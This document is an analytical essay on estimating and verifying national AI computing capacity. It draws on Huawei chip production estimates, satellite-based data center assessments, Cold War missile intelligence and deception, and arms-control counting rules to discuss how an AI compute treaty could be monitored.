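Chip production provides a check on the SemiAnalysis total. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, with the 2026 chips equal to 880,000 H100s. Even if all the 2025 chips had been 910Cs, the two years' output would equal about 1.5 million H100s. At Horinger's ratio, those chips would need about 3 GW of IT power, roughly an eighth of the SemiAnalysis total. Most of the remaining capacity must therefore hold other companies' chips, ordinary servers or nothing. The check does not give the national total, because it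 leaves out Nvidia chips, chips from other Chinese designers and anything made before 2025.

Epoch AI derives the 2026 figure mostly from memory, the component in shortest supply. Powerful AI chips usually need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips, and China makes little of it. The estimate has four parts:

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
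| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory of a simpler type | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

The total matches a press report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. The match is only partly reassuring, because the figure for the 950PR, half the total, also comes from a report of Huawei's plans. Another third of the chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, which is hard to count. Epoch AI can at least name the suppliers, whereas American analysts in 1960 had to guess whether the Soviet Union had one missile factory or two.

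Epoch AI's chip counts for each site already depend on sales figures, so production figures are a better check on power estimates than on those counts. If Huawei's chips need about 3 GW and a search finds only 1 GW of halls with enough cooling for AI, the search has missed sites, or many chips are still in warehouses or abroad. If it finds 6 GW, some of the halls are empty or contain chips from elsewhere.

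"China's compute" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the chips on Chinese territory or all the chips Chinese companies can use. Only the second includes capacity abroad, which its owners or host governments could cut off. Everlyn and colleagues expect the capacity that Chinese companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 GW. They also report that these companies rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud providers.

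### How fast a forecast goes out of date

If the computing capacity of the world's largest site doubles every seven months, an estimate that was correct when made will be 55 percent of the true figure six months later and 30 percent after a year. National totals need not grow that fast, but any growth makes an old figure too low. An analyst who compares a new American total with a Chinese one from the previous year would exaggerate the American lead.

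Rapid growth also makes forecasts easier to grade. In Wohlstetter's example, the forecaster's errors looked small because the total included 900 missiles already counted. When capacity more than triples in a year, over two-thirds of the new total did not exist at the time of the forecast, so the older capacity does little to mask errors.

Construction gives analysts some warning, which is partly why the American missile forecast of September 1961 held up. A silo in the 1960s took about a year and a half to finish. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100 MW data center in under 12 months, so photographs of construction in China help to forecast about a year ahead. Beyond that, an analyst has to predict decisions that, in McNamara's words, "our opponents, themselves, may not yet have made."

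Supply limits can support longer-range forecasts. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign memory stockpile in 2026, and calculates that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's computing capacity through 2028. It also calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China supplied, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. A range of 1 to 11 percent is too wide for plans that depend on how many data centers China will have, but it rules out Huawei matching Nvidia by 2028, provided that memory remains the bottleneck.

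## Allowing for concealment and exaggeration

The calculations so far assume that the other side ignores the satellites overhead, which governments rarely do. Some have hidden weapons, which can make an estimate too low, and others have pretended to have weapons they lacked, which can make it too high. An analyst can correct for deception only by knowing which kind it is.

### Boasting and hiding in the Soviet Union

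*Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* (Mihalka, 1982) compared Soviet leaders' claims about their nuclear forces with what they deployed, and concluded that the leaders feigned strength when they were weak and parity when they were strong.

Khrushchev's missile claims fit the first half of the rule. In November 1958 he began to talk of producing ICBMs, and a year later he boasted of having enough to wipe out every likely opponent. His defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, added that launch sites were easy to hide, which gave believers a reason why none had been found. The Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers in mid-1961. It apparently never built dummy missiles to back up the claims. Mihalka suggests that Soviet leaders may have thought American cameras could not reach that far inland, or that nobody passed the claims on to the people who would have built the dummies.

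Khrushchev boasted in 1962 that Soviet interceptors could hit a fly in space. From 1965 Soviet generals described a mobile ICBM that they said no satellite could locate, which made the claim hard to disprove. The Soviet Union deployed only 60 of these missiles and put them in silos.

Other cases don't fit this pattern well. In 1956, a year after the Moscow air display inflated American estimates of Soviet bombers, the Soviets showed the US Air Force's chief of staff, General Nathan Twining, seven heavy bombers and some outdated factories. Mihalka thinks the Soviets wanted to lower the estimates, although they were still far behind. They were also behind in 1962, when they secretly shipped missiles to Cuba. They hid the voyage carefully, but the crews laid out the launch sites in the same pattern as at home and did not camouflage them until after the American blockade began. As the Soviets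 caught up later in the decade, they did not try to hide their new silos. Brezhnev had complained in 1965 that Western figures for Soviet missiles were too low.

The second half of the rule concerns the 1970s, when Soviet commanders stopped talking about defeating an aggressor and began talking about retaliation. From about 1974, Brezhnev described parity as the goal. Mihalka reads this as an effort to keep the United States calm while Soviet forces pulled ahead. That reading depends on the Soviet Union having been ahead, as many Americans believed in 1982. But the Soviet documents that Podvig later studied show that Soviet missiles were much less accurate than American agencies had thought, so the talk of parity may have been close to the truth.

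The same documents count against a theory, which Mihalka doubts, that the Soviets rigged their flight tests to make their missiles look inaccurate. Public claims exaggerated their accuracy instead. In 1967 an East German newspaper reported that Soviet ICBMs were landing within 160 meters of their targets, but the Soviet documents give 650 to 700 meters for missiles deployed seven years later.

Mihalka also concedes that there is little direct evidence of a deliberate program. The main exception is the memoir of Ladislav Bittman, a former Czechoslovak disinformation officer. Bittman recalls that from 1963 the Czechoslovak army planted false reports in the press and fed others to Western intelligence through hundreds of double agents. It also built fake missile ramps and staged false troop movements. The operation was very expensive, and Bittman's department saw no reaction from NATO.

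The purpose of a weapon seems to predict deception better than the balance of forces does. Governments advertise weapons they want a rival to fear and hide those a rival could still stop. Khrushchev boasted to deter an attack, but he hid the missiles in Cuba, which the United States could block until they were ready to fire. Syria also disguised its reactor at Al Kibar, which Israel bombed once it was discovered. This rule is harder to use than Mihalka's, because an analyst has to guess the other side's purpose first.

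### India's nuclear tests

India exploded three nuclear devices at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, on May 11, 1998, and two more on May 13. American agencies had watched the site for years but gave no warning. In 1995 they had seen test preparations there in satellite images, and the US government had used the evidence to press India to stop. India held off, but its engineers learned what American analysts looked for.

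Clark (2021) describes how the Indians avoided showing those signs again. Crews worked at night and returned heavy machines to their usual parking spots by dawn. They covered evidence of the shafts with netting and hid the cables with sand and local plants. The Indians assumed that Americans were listening to the range's communications, so they gave the shafts code names such as "White House" and "Taj Mahal". Scientists traveled in small groups under false identities, saying they were going to a conference.

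An analyst comparing one day's picture with the next saw the same machines in the same places. Such pictures suggest that nothing is happening, but how strongly they suggest it depends on whether the other side knows which signs to avoid. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a government is preparing a test, and that satellites would catch the preparations 80 percent of the time. Finding nothing lowers the chance to 17 percent. If the government has learned which signs to avoid and the satellites would catch the preparations only 20 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 44 percent.

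American officials had started from a much lower figure. The Bharatiya Janata Party had campaigned on making India a nuclear power and took office in March, but Washington treated the promise as election talk. CIA director George Tenet later wrote that he had told the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, "we did not have a clue," according to Rediff.

Tenet asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to review the failure. His report is classified, but the government released its general content, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Chairman Richard Shelby Comments on the Jeremiah Report* (1998). Jeremiah told reporters that intelligence and policy officials had both assumed India's new leaders would behave as Americans would, the same mirror-imaging that had distorted estimates of Soviet forces. The review recommended bringing in outside experts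 and people who would challenge the prevailing view, especially when a new government takes power. It also called for clearer intelligence-collection priorities, better human sources, and more image analysts, because satellites were taking more pictures than the current staff could study.

Most of these remedies would have given analysts a better starting probability, so that a run of ordinary-looking pictures reassured them less, but would not have revealed anything under the netting. They are also hard to carry out. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, the official explanations for missing India's first test, in 1974, were "strikingly similar" to those of 1998. DNA, an Indian newspaper, reported that Jeffrey Richelson, who obtained the documents, attributed the failure partly to American inattention and partly to Indian security.

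### Inflated claims about data centers

Companies have reasons to overstate their data centers, because large numbers attract investors, customers and staff. In January 2026 Elon Musk claimed that xAI's Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, with 550,000 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI checked this against the cooling equipment visible at the site and found about 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI said in a January 19 post that this much cooling could not support 550,000 chips at full power even in winter, when chillers work best, and that the site would probably reach 1 GW in May.

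The gap was too large for errors in the method to explain. At 1.74 to 2.04 kilowatts per chip, 350 MW would supply at most 170,000 to 200,000 chips. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a chiller could have, at the extreme, twice the capacity that Epoch AI's model gives it. Even if every chiller did, the total would be 700 MW.

The claim was premature rather than invented. SpaceX's filing implied about 946 MW of IT power by June. Epoch AI had also been too optimistic, expecting in 2025 that the site would pass 1 GW of total power in February. The company in Ajman also made premature claims about its steelwork and opening date. It therefore makes sense to treat a company's announcement as a forecast and look for the cooling before adding the site to a total.

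Governments might exaggerate for other reasons, such as deterring a rival or strengthening their position before talks on limits. Chips make up most of the cost of an AI data center, so a state could build halls with cooling and power but few chips for much less than a fully equipped site would cost. Compute estimates based on cooling equipment would then be too high. Comparing them with chip production would help, because a large bluff would imply more chips than the country could have obtained.

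### Hidden data centers

A state that wanted to hide computing capacity could spread it over many small sites, put it underground or convert existing buildings. Any of these facilities would still need electricity, cooling, chips and people.

Electricity and heat are the most useful signs at large sites, whether above or below ground, but the power equipment may not be next to the data hall. According to Epoch AI, xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, identifies the location as an old power plant. xAI was not hiding the turbines, but an analyst who looked only at the land around the data center would have missed much of its power supply. Converted buildings usually gain new outdoor equipment, so comparing images from before and after the work can reveal the conversion.

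Small sites give weaker signs of both kinds, which makes evidence from chip purchases and staff more important. Suppose China wanted to hide computing capacity equivalent to 100,000 H100s. At 0.76 of an H100 each, that would take about 132,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, or 15 percent of those sold by March 2026. Analysts would notice that many missing chips if they knew where the rest were. But Epoch AI's database covers only about half of the world's AI capacity, so the missing chips could simply be in data centers that nobody has catalogued.

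People are harder to account for in advance, but even a small chance that each person will talk adds up across a large group. If 500 people knew about a secret site, and each independently had a 0.2 percent chance of revealing it in any year, the chance of at least one disclosure that year would be 63 percent (1 − 0.998^500). Careful vetting would lower that figure, and fear of punishment might lower it much further.

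Secrecy also causes delays, which are expensive when chips lose value quickly. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt of IT power. At that rate, a 100 MW site costs about $3.8 billion. If it lost a third of its value in a year, a six-month delay would cost over $600 million, before any spending on disguise. Using several small sites would also make a single large training run less efficient, because links between sites are slower than links within one campus. These drawbacks would discourage a company, but a government that thought the capacity decisive might accept them, as India accepted the trouble of working at night.

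### Who controls the pictures

Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists can check such claims only if they can buy satellite images, and in 2026 American companies stopped selling some. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, Planet Labs, which photographs most of the world's land every day, delayed new images of the Gulf region by four days, then by two weeks. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reports that both major American firms, Planet and Vantor, were delaying or blocking images in early March. On April 4 Planet made its restriction indefinite. Planet said the US government had asked all imagery providers to do the same (Shakil, 2026).

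The stated reason was that Iran might use the pictures to target American forces. Sam Lair, a nonproliferation researcher quoted in CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), thought a two-week delay would solve that problem and suspected that embarrassing revelations were the reason for the longer delay. Commercial images had helped show that an American strike had probably hit a school. Vantor denied receiving an explicit request and cited its own policies.

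The government did not have to give an order. American satellite imaging companies need a federal license that lets officials restrict images for national security, but CJR reports that officials have never formally used this power. In October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in fine detail. In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), the researcher Ollie Ballinger explains that requests work because the government is the companies' biggest customer.

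Sources disagree about what has happened since April. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet had restored its Middle East imagery. But Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, described restrictions in November covering wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, and Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported limits on November 30. According to Altagrove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue*, Planet's chief executive says that core customers never lost access and that the hold concerns publication. A hold on publication would still limit research groups whose purpose is to publish.

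The rules on commercial satellite imaging may tighten. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

None of these restrictions targeted data centers, but they covered the Gulf states, and therefore Ajman. Free Sentinel-2 images remained available, but they are too coarse for estimating a data center's capacity.

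Finer pictures came from Airbus in France and from Iran. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the Washington Post found 128 images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2. The Iranian images appeared genuine but were incomplete, since the reporters found ten more damaged or destroyed structures in older Planet pictures. A government could mislead in the same way by supplying genuine but incomplete images of its own data centers.

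Buying images from another country does not remove the dependence. Kelevitch reports that European export controls delayed images of the Gulf of Oman in July after Washington objected to their release. The United Arab Emirates has its own radar satellites, but built them with a Finnish company that is subject to those controls. The United States and China could monitor a compute agreement with their own satellites. Most other countries would have to buy images, often from companies that answer to one of the governments being checked.

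## Writing a limit that outsiders can check

Analysts in 1960 had to estimate whatever the Soviet Union chose to build and happened to leave in view, but treaty drafters can choose which object to limit and require each side to keep it visible. A treaty's counting rule specifies which visible object counts toward a limit, and for how much. The United States and the Soviet Union spent two decades working out such rules for missiles, and added inspectors when pictures were not enough.

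### Counting launchers

A missile can be hidden in any large shed, but a silo can't be moved and takes more than a year to dig, so SALT I limited launchers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to dig no new ICBM silos, to leave the size of existing ones roughly unchanged, and to cap the number of launch tubes on submarines. Under Article V, which the National Academies reprint, each side checked compliance using its own "national technical means", such as reconnaissance satellites.

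Launchers were easy to count, but their number was a poor measure of strength. The agreement did not cover bombers or warheads, so both sides could put several warheads on each missile and aim them at different targets. The limit on silo size also failed in one case, when Soviet engineers fitted the SS-19 into slightly enlarged silos built for the much smaller SS-11. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capabilities of the United States to Monitor the SALT II Treaty* (1979) concluded that this had defeated the safeguard American negotiators thought they had against heavier missiles.

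The second agreement, SALT II, tried to limit warheads without requiring anyone to look inside a missile. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) allowed each side 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981, with a lower ceiling for launchers of missiles with several independently aimed warheads. A satellite can't see how many warheads are under a nose cone, but other sensors can follow a flight test. So if a side had ever tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, the treaty counted every launcher of that type as holding one, whatever was really inside. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, every launcher counted toward the lower ceiling.

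For aircraft, the treaty required "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible physical features that show a plane can't do a particular job, so a painted label would not have been enough. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers of the same Bison type that had set off the bomber gap. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, it had to alter them so that satellite images would show they could not serve as bombers.

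In Article XV, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. A note to the article banned shelters over silos if they impeded verification. Another allowed each side to encrypt the radio signals from its test missiles, except where this would hide a violation. The article did not require either side to change existing construction practices, so concealment that was already routine could continue.

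The Senate committee judged that the United States could monitor most of the counting limits with high or high-moderate confidence. Limits on the quality of weapons were harder to monitor, and the United States could monitor a few provisions only with low confidence. The committee still thought the treaty would make Soviet forces easier to monitor, because without it Moscow could hide as much as it liked. It also expected the Soviets to exploit every ambiguity, but under SALT I they had stopped expanding their concealment when American officials complained persistently in the joint commission that handled disputes.

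### What the INF and START treaties added

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Satellites alone could not verify the ban because the main Soviet missile it banned, the SS-20, traveled on a truck. Each side therefore declared its missiles and let the other side's inspectors in.

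A week after the signing, Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, described the checks in a speech included in the CIA's hearing file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Inspectors would count the declared missiles, watch crews destroy them, confirm that none remained, and return to the old bases at short notice. They would also monitor what left the factory that had assembled the SS-20.

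Even this arrangement caused friction. Hafemeister reports in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that in March 1990 Soviet officials blocked the machine that X-rayed missiles leaving the Votkinsk plant. They allowed it again ten days later, after the Americans had changed their procedures.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) talks were harder because they aimed to limit weapons rather than ban them. A single missile is evidence that a ban has been violated, but checking a ceiling requires a count. Nitze explained that each side would declare how many warheads it had on each type of missile, and inspectors would check deployed missiles. Bombers can change their load quickly, so the negotiators agreed to count each type as carrying a fixed number of cruise missiles, regardless of how many a plane could carry. The Soviets also agreed in principle to inspections of suspect sites.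 Hafemeister writes that the START text grew to 280 pages partly because its drafters wanted to avoid the procedural quarrels of the INF Treaty.

Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union could still hide a missile somewhere. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of preventing that, and Washington did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States. Nitze instead proposed a standard of detecting any violation large enough to matter militarily, early enough to respond. A few hidden missiles would not matter militarily, because the Soviets could not test them or train crews on them without being seen.

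### The SS-20 count

The Soviet Union's declaration of 650 SS-20 missiles let the public compare the agencies' estimates with an official figure. In October 1985 a State Department official said the United States counted 441 SS-20 launchers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet SS-20 Force Not Cut, U.S. Asserts*. To estimate the number of missiles from the number of launchers, analysts had to assume how many spare missiles went with each launcher.

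A February 1988 article from the New York City Tribune, also in the CIA's file, gives the American estimates. The CIA and the State Department estimated the force at 550 to 600 missiles in 1987 and raised that to 700 after seeing the declaration. A draft National Intelligence Estimate put it at 950. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) estimated 1,000 to 1,200, because it assumed at least one spare missile per launcher in the field and another 200 to 300 in storage. Some DIA estimates assumed five missiles per launcher, which would have put the total at about 2,200. The article relies on unnamed sources, but Belcher (1988), in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, reported a similar gap from Senate testimony.

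Senator Jesse Helms used the DIA's figure to argue that Moscow was hiding up to 300 missiles and had broken the treaty before it took effect. He suggested that someone had "cooked" the books at the agencies that accepted the Soviet number. The Tribune reported pressure in the other direction. According to one of its sources, officials at a Pentagon meeting in late January 1988 ordered the DIA's director, Leonard Perroots, to lower the estimate. Perroots refused because there was no new intelligence to justify a change. Nitze told the Senate that the Soviet data generally fell within the range of American estimates, which was true mainly because the range was so wide.

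Crews destroyed the last of 654 SS-20s at the Kapustin Yar test range in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019). Hafemeister's figures for what the Soviet Union had eliminated by the end of that month show why the estimates had differed so much.

| Soviet missile | Launchers destroyed | Missiles destroyed | Missiles per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | 509 | 654 | 1.3 |
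| SS-4 | 72 | 149 | 2.1 |
| SS-23 | 106 | 239 | 2.3 |
| SS-12 | 132 | 718 | 5.4 |

The DIA's ratio of at least two missiles per launcher was too high for the SS-20, and its ratio of five was far too high, but five would have been about right for the SS-12. The Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* listed 110 to 120 SS-12s when the treaty was signed. That is close to the number of launchers but less than a sixth of the number of missiles. A launcher count is therefore a poor guide to the number of missiles unless the ratio for that type is known.

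The destruction of 654 SS-20 missiles does not prove that there were no others. But the US government's March 1993 compliance report, written after the Soviet Union had collapsed, listed no hidden SS-20 force. It did include 72 SS-23s that Moscow had transferred to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty took effect. Washington learned of them only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its share. Hafemeister writes that American negotiators had not asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss the American-made missiles that West Germany owned.

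The CIA's SS-20 estimate before the declaration was 8 to 15 percent below the Soviet figure, and the DIA's was 54 to 85 percent above it. In 1985 Helms had complained to Reagan about the CIA's "long-standing habit" of underestimating Soviet forces, in a letter now in the CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988). The CIA's SS-20 estimate was indeed too low, but the estimate from the DIA, the agency Helms preferred, was much further off.

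### Satellites without inspectors

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Uppsala University (2026) notes that this left the two largest arsenals without a formal monitoring framework for the first time in decades. President Putin had offered to keep the treaty's limits for another year. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) defended President Trump's decision not to extend the treaty. Russia had already suspended its participation and opposed intrusive inspections.

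*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists report from the months before New START expired, proposed an interim agreement that satellites could check if both sides helped. The two governments would keep the treaty's limits, resume exchanging data and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Crews would open silo doors while a satellite passed, to show whether there was a missile inside, and mobile launchers and bombers would carry unique markings. Crews could also uncover the re-entry vehicles on a missile, the cones that carry the warheads, so that a satellite could count them.

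The case for the plan is strongest for launchers. Korda and his colleagues at the federation could not confirm from commercial images that China had loaded more than 100 of its new silos. Under the plan, one pass over open silos would show how many held missiles that day. Morić and Korda suggest that an informal version might attract China, which has a much smaller arsenal and would be unlikely to accept a full treaty.

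Satellite verification is weaker for warheads. Morić and Korda concede that a satellite can't distinguish a real warhead from a decoy, so displaying a missile's warheads would give only an upper limit on their number. That limit would hold only for the day of the satellite's pass, because crews could add warheads after covering the missile. The plan's alternative is a counting rule, such as New START's, which counts each bomber as one warhead.

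Morić and Korda's main precedent is SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union observed until 1986 although the US Senate never ratified it. The treaty is a precedent for counting launchers from space, but not warheads, which it counted by missile type. It also did not prevent disputes, since the US compliance report later listed the SS-25, a new Soviet missile, as a violation.

The plan also depends partly on commercial satellites. A non-interference promise would bar governments from blinding each other's satellites, but it would not require a company to sell images, as Planet's customers found this year.

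Uppsala University argues that verified agreements need mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability, and that the period when this was possible has ended. The INF Treaty fits the claim about trust poorly, since Nitze was still describing "profound mistrust and suspicion" between the two sides a week after they signed it. Morić and Korda's proposal requires less than trust, but each side would still have to open its silos on schedule. It is unknown whether Moscow or Washington would agree to that, and as of September no successor to New START was in sight.

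### Choosing a unit for AI

A limit on AI could count at least three things.

| Unit | What outsiders can check | How well it tracks capability |
|---|---|---|
| IT power of a site | Cooling equipment and substations, at large sites | Poorly over time, since newer chips do more per megawatt |
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | National sales and production, roughly, but nothing inside a hall | Better, but it leaves out networks, software and algorithms |
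| Operations in a training run | Almost nothing without the operator's records | Best for a single model, but less well as algorithms improve |

The easier a unit is to see, the less it reveals about capability. SALT I had this problem with launchers, and a freeze on megawatts would probably have it too, because each side would install more efficient chips at the permitted sites. If computing per watt improves by 40 percent a year, as assumed earlier, a fixed power limit would allow 2.7 times as much computing after three years. To hold computing constant, the limit would have to fall by 29 percent a year, and governments would have to agree in advance to switch off or convert buildings they had just paid for.

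A treaty could adapt SALT II's type rule by counting every megawatt at an AI data center as if it powered the most efficient chips the country had installed anywhere. Outsiders would then not need to know which chips were in each hall. But the rule would overstate the compute of countries with mixed equipment. A 100 MW hall full of Huawei chips has about 48,000 H100-equivalents, but it would count as up to 144,000 if the same country also ran recent Nvidia chips. Its government would reasonably object. Applying the rule would also require evidence of which chips a country had, and installing a new chip gives no outside signal comparable to a missile's flight test.

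Observable differences could make the rule less harsh. At Horinger, Epoch AI excluded buildings that had too little cooling for dense AI servers. A treaty could likewise exempt any hall whose visible cooling could not support many AI chips. Like the alterations to the Bison tankers, the exemption would depend on a physical limit. An operator who later wanted to use the hall for AI would have to add cooling outdoors, where satellites could see it.

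The ban on concealment would need more careful drafting. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans, and Chinese operators often put substations indoors for reasons unrelated to concealment. SALT II exempted existing construction practices, and a similar exemption for data centers would cover many of the buildings that are hardest to assess from imagery. A stricter rule could require owners to announce a new hall before roofing it, so that satellites could photograph the floor layout.

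### Setting the alarm

Suppose a treaty limits each site to 100 MW of IT power. An estimate of 110 MW does not show that the owner has broken the limit, because the method may be off by more than 10 MW. The verifier therefore has to decide how far above the limit an estimate must be to trigger an alarm.

The calculation below assumes that Epoch AI's accuracy holds, with 80 percent of estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and that the errors are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. In a bell curve, 80 percent of cases lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

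ln 1.4 / 1.28 = 0.263

Five percent of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so a site exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of an estimate more than 1.54 times the limit (e^(1.645 × 0.263)). If the verifier flags every site with an estimate above 154 MW, it will wrongly flag one in 20 of the sites exactly at the limit.

A site at twice the limit, or 200 MW, escapes detection only if its estimate is below 154 MW. That takes an error of one standard deviation downward, which happens about 16 percent of the time, so the verifier would catch about 84 percent of such sites. Flagging only estimates above 184 MW would cut false alarms to 1 percent but catch only 62 percent of sites at twice the limit.

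| True size, as a multiple of the limit | Chance of a flag above 1.54 times the limit | Chance of a flag above 1.84 times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 1.25 | 21% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% |
| 2 | 84% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 97% |

An owner who built a site 25% over the limit would usually not be caught. Drafters worried about 200 MW sites should therefore set the limit at about 100 MW.

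A limit on H100-equivalents would add uncertainty about the chips to the uncertainty about power. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Horinger, 36,000 to 141,000, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.41 on a natural-log scale. With errors of that size, the verifier would have to set the alarm at almost twice the limit to keep false alarms at 5 percent, and it would catch only about half of the sites with twice the permitted compute.

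A second method would help if its errors were independent of the first method's, but another photograph of the same fans would add very little. For example, the verifier could take the geometric mean of two equally accurate estimates, one from cooling and one from the substation. With the alarm set at 1.36 times the limit, the false alarm rate would still be 5 percent, and the verifier would catch 98 percent of sites at twice the limit.

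Shared errors have the opposite effect. If the conversion factor ran 20 percent high at every site, the share of false alarms at the limit would rise from 5 to 17 percent. The United States made this kind of mistake in the 1980s when it estimated the power of Soviet underground nuclear tests from seismic waves. It corrected far too little for differences between the rock at the Soviet and American test sites, so Soviet tests looked larger than they were. Hafemeister, who led the State Department's technical work on the question in 1987, recalls that the responsible committee split three to three on whether Moscow had probably broken the treaty limiting test size. Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. In 1988 the two sides let each other measure explosions on site, and in 1990 the United States withdrew the charge.

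### Layers of evidence

Satellites can't show which chips are inside a hall or what they are computing, so the most detailed proposals for verifying AI compute rely mainly on other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, including Lennart Heim, is about rules for clusters that use thousands of chips for months. Verifiers would have to confirm both that declared computing is what the operator claims and that there is no undeclared computing at known or hidden sites.

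The paper proposes six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

1. security features inside the chips that record what they run;
2. devices that tap the network between chips;
3. sensors such as power meters, with a trusted cluster that re-runs part of the declared work;
4. whistleblower programs;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

If a violator had a 50 percent chance of beating each of the six layers, and the layers were independent, the chance of beating all six would be under 2 percent. But the paper warns that violators will probably be able to get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three depend on people and need little preparation. On the same assumptions, a violator would have a 12.5 percent chance of beating all three. The true figure could be higher, because a state that can frighten its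 staff into silence weakens both whistleblower programs and interviews.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the chips. Without inspectors or cameras on site, verifiers could confirm each chip's rough location by timing its replies to signals from servers in known places, provided that nobody could extract the secret key the chip uses to sign those replies. Verifiers would then exclude sites that could not support a large training run and ask operators of the remaining sites for "compute accounting", which means showing that too few chip-hours are unexplained for a forbidden run.

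The larger the site, the stricter that accounting has to be. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 10^25 operations take about 350,000 H100-days. A site with 10,000 H100s has 900,000 chip-days in 90 days, so the operator has to account for at least 61 percent of them to rule out a run of that size. A site with 100,000 H100s has to account for at least 96 percent. Photographs are not nearly that precise, and even power meters might not be.

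Scher and Thiergart also describe a physical restriction that would avoid some of this work. An operator could link chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer users' questions, which needs little traffic between them, but they could not efficiently train one large model together. Inspectors would need to check the wiring but not see any code.

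Baker and colleagues list satellite images only as a less robust supplement to the six layers. That seems right for deciding whether an operator has complied, but it may undervalue images for deciding where to send inspectors. Suppose a country declares 200 sites. Forty are exactly at the limit, one is secretly at twice the limit, and the rest are far below it. With seven inspections a year and no other evidence, inspectors have a 3.5 percent chance of picking the violator. If they first flag every site with an image-based estimate above 1.54 times the limit, they will get about two false alarms on average and have an 84 percent chance of flagging the violator. Seven visits would usually cover every flagged site.

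Analysts can also use overhead images to check the declaration. If a treaty required owners to declare every data center above 50 MW, whatever its purpose, any undeclared one would be a violation. Analysts would not have to show that it trained AI models, which they can rarely do from images. They would still have to tell data centers from factories, and failing to find small undeclared sites would still be weak evidence that there were none.

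Inspectors who rely on declarations alone could be misled. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that IAEA safeguards, especially before the 1990s, focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although in every case someone discovered the program, or the government abandoned it, before it produced a weapon. A compute treaty would therefore need a right to visit suspect sites. Without that right, a government might have to negotiate for access to a suspicious building, as Washington did for the site at Kumchang-ri.

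### What better monitoring costs

Every inspector, meter and network tap also gathers information unrelated to compliance, and Daley argues that improving them can make an agreement harder to reach. Even a series of reports stating only that no run exceeded a threshold might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of idle and broken chips might reveal how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis. The other side could store this data and analyze it later with better AI. A government that expects this will offer less data, which leaves more uncertainty. The other side, or its domestic critics, will then demand more access, and the cycle repeats.

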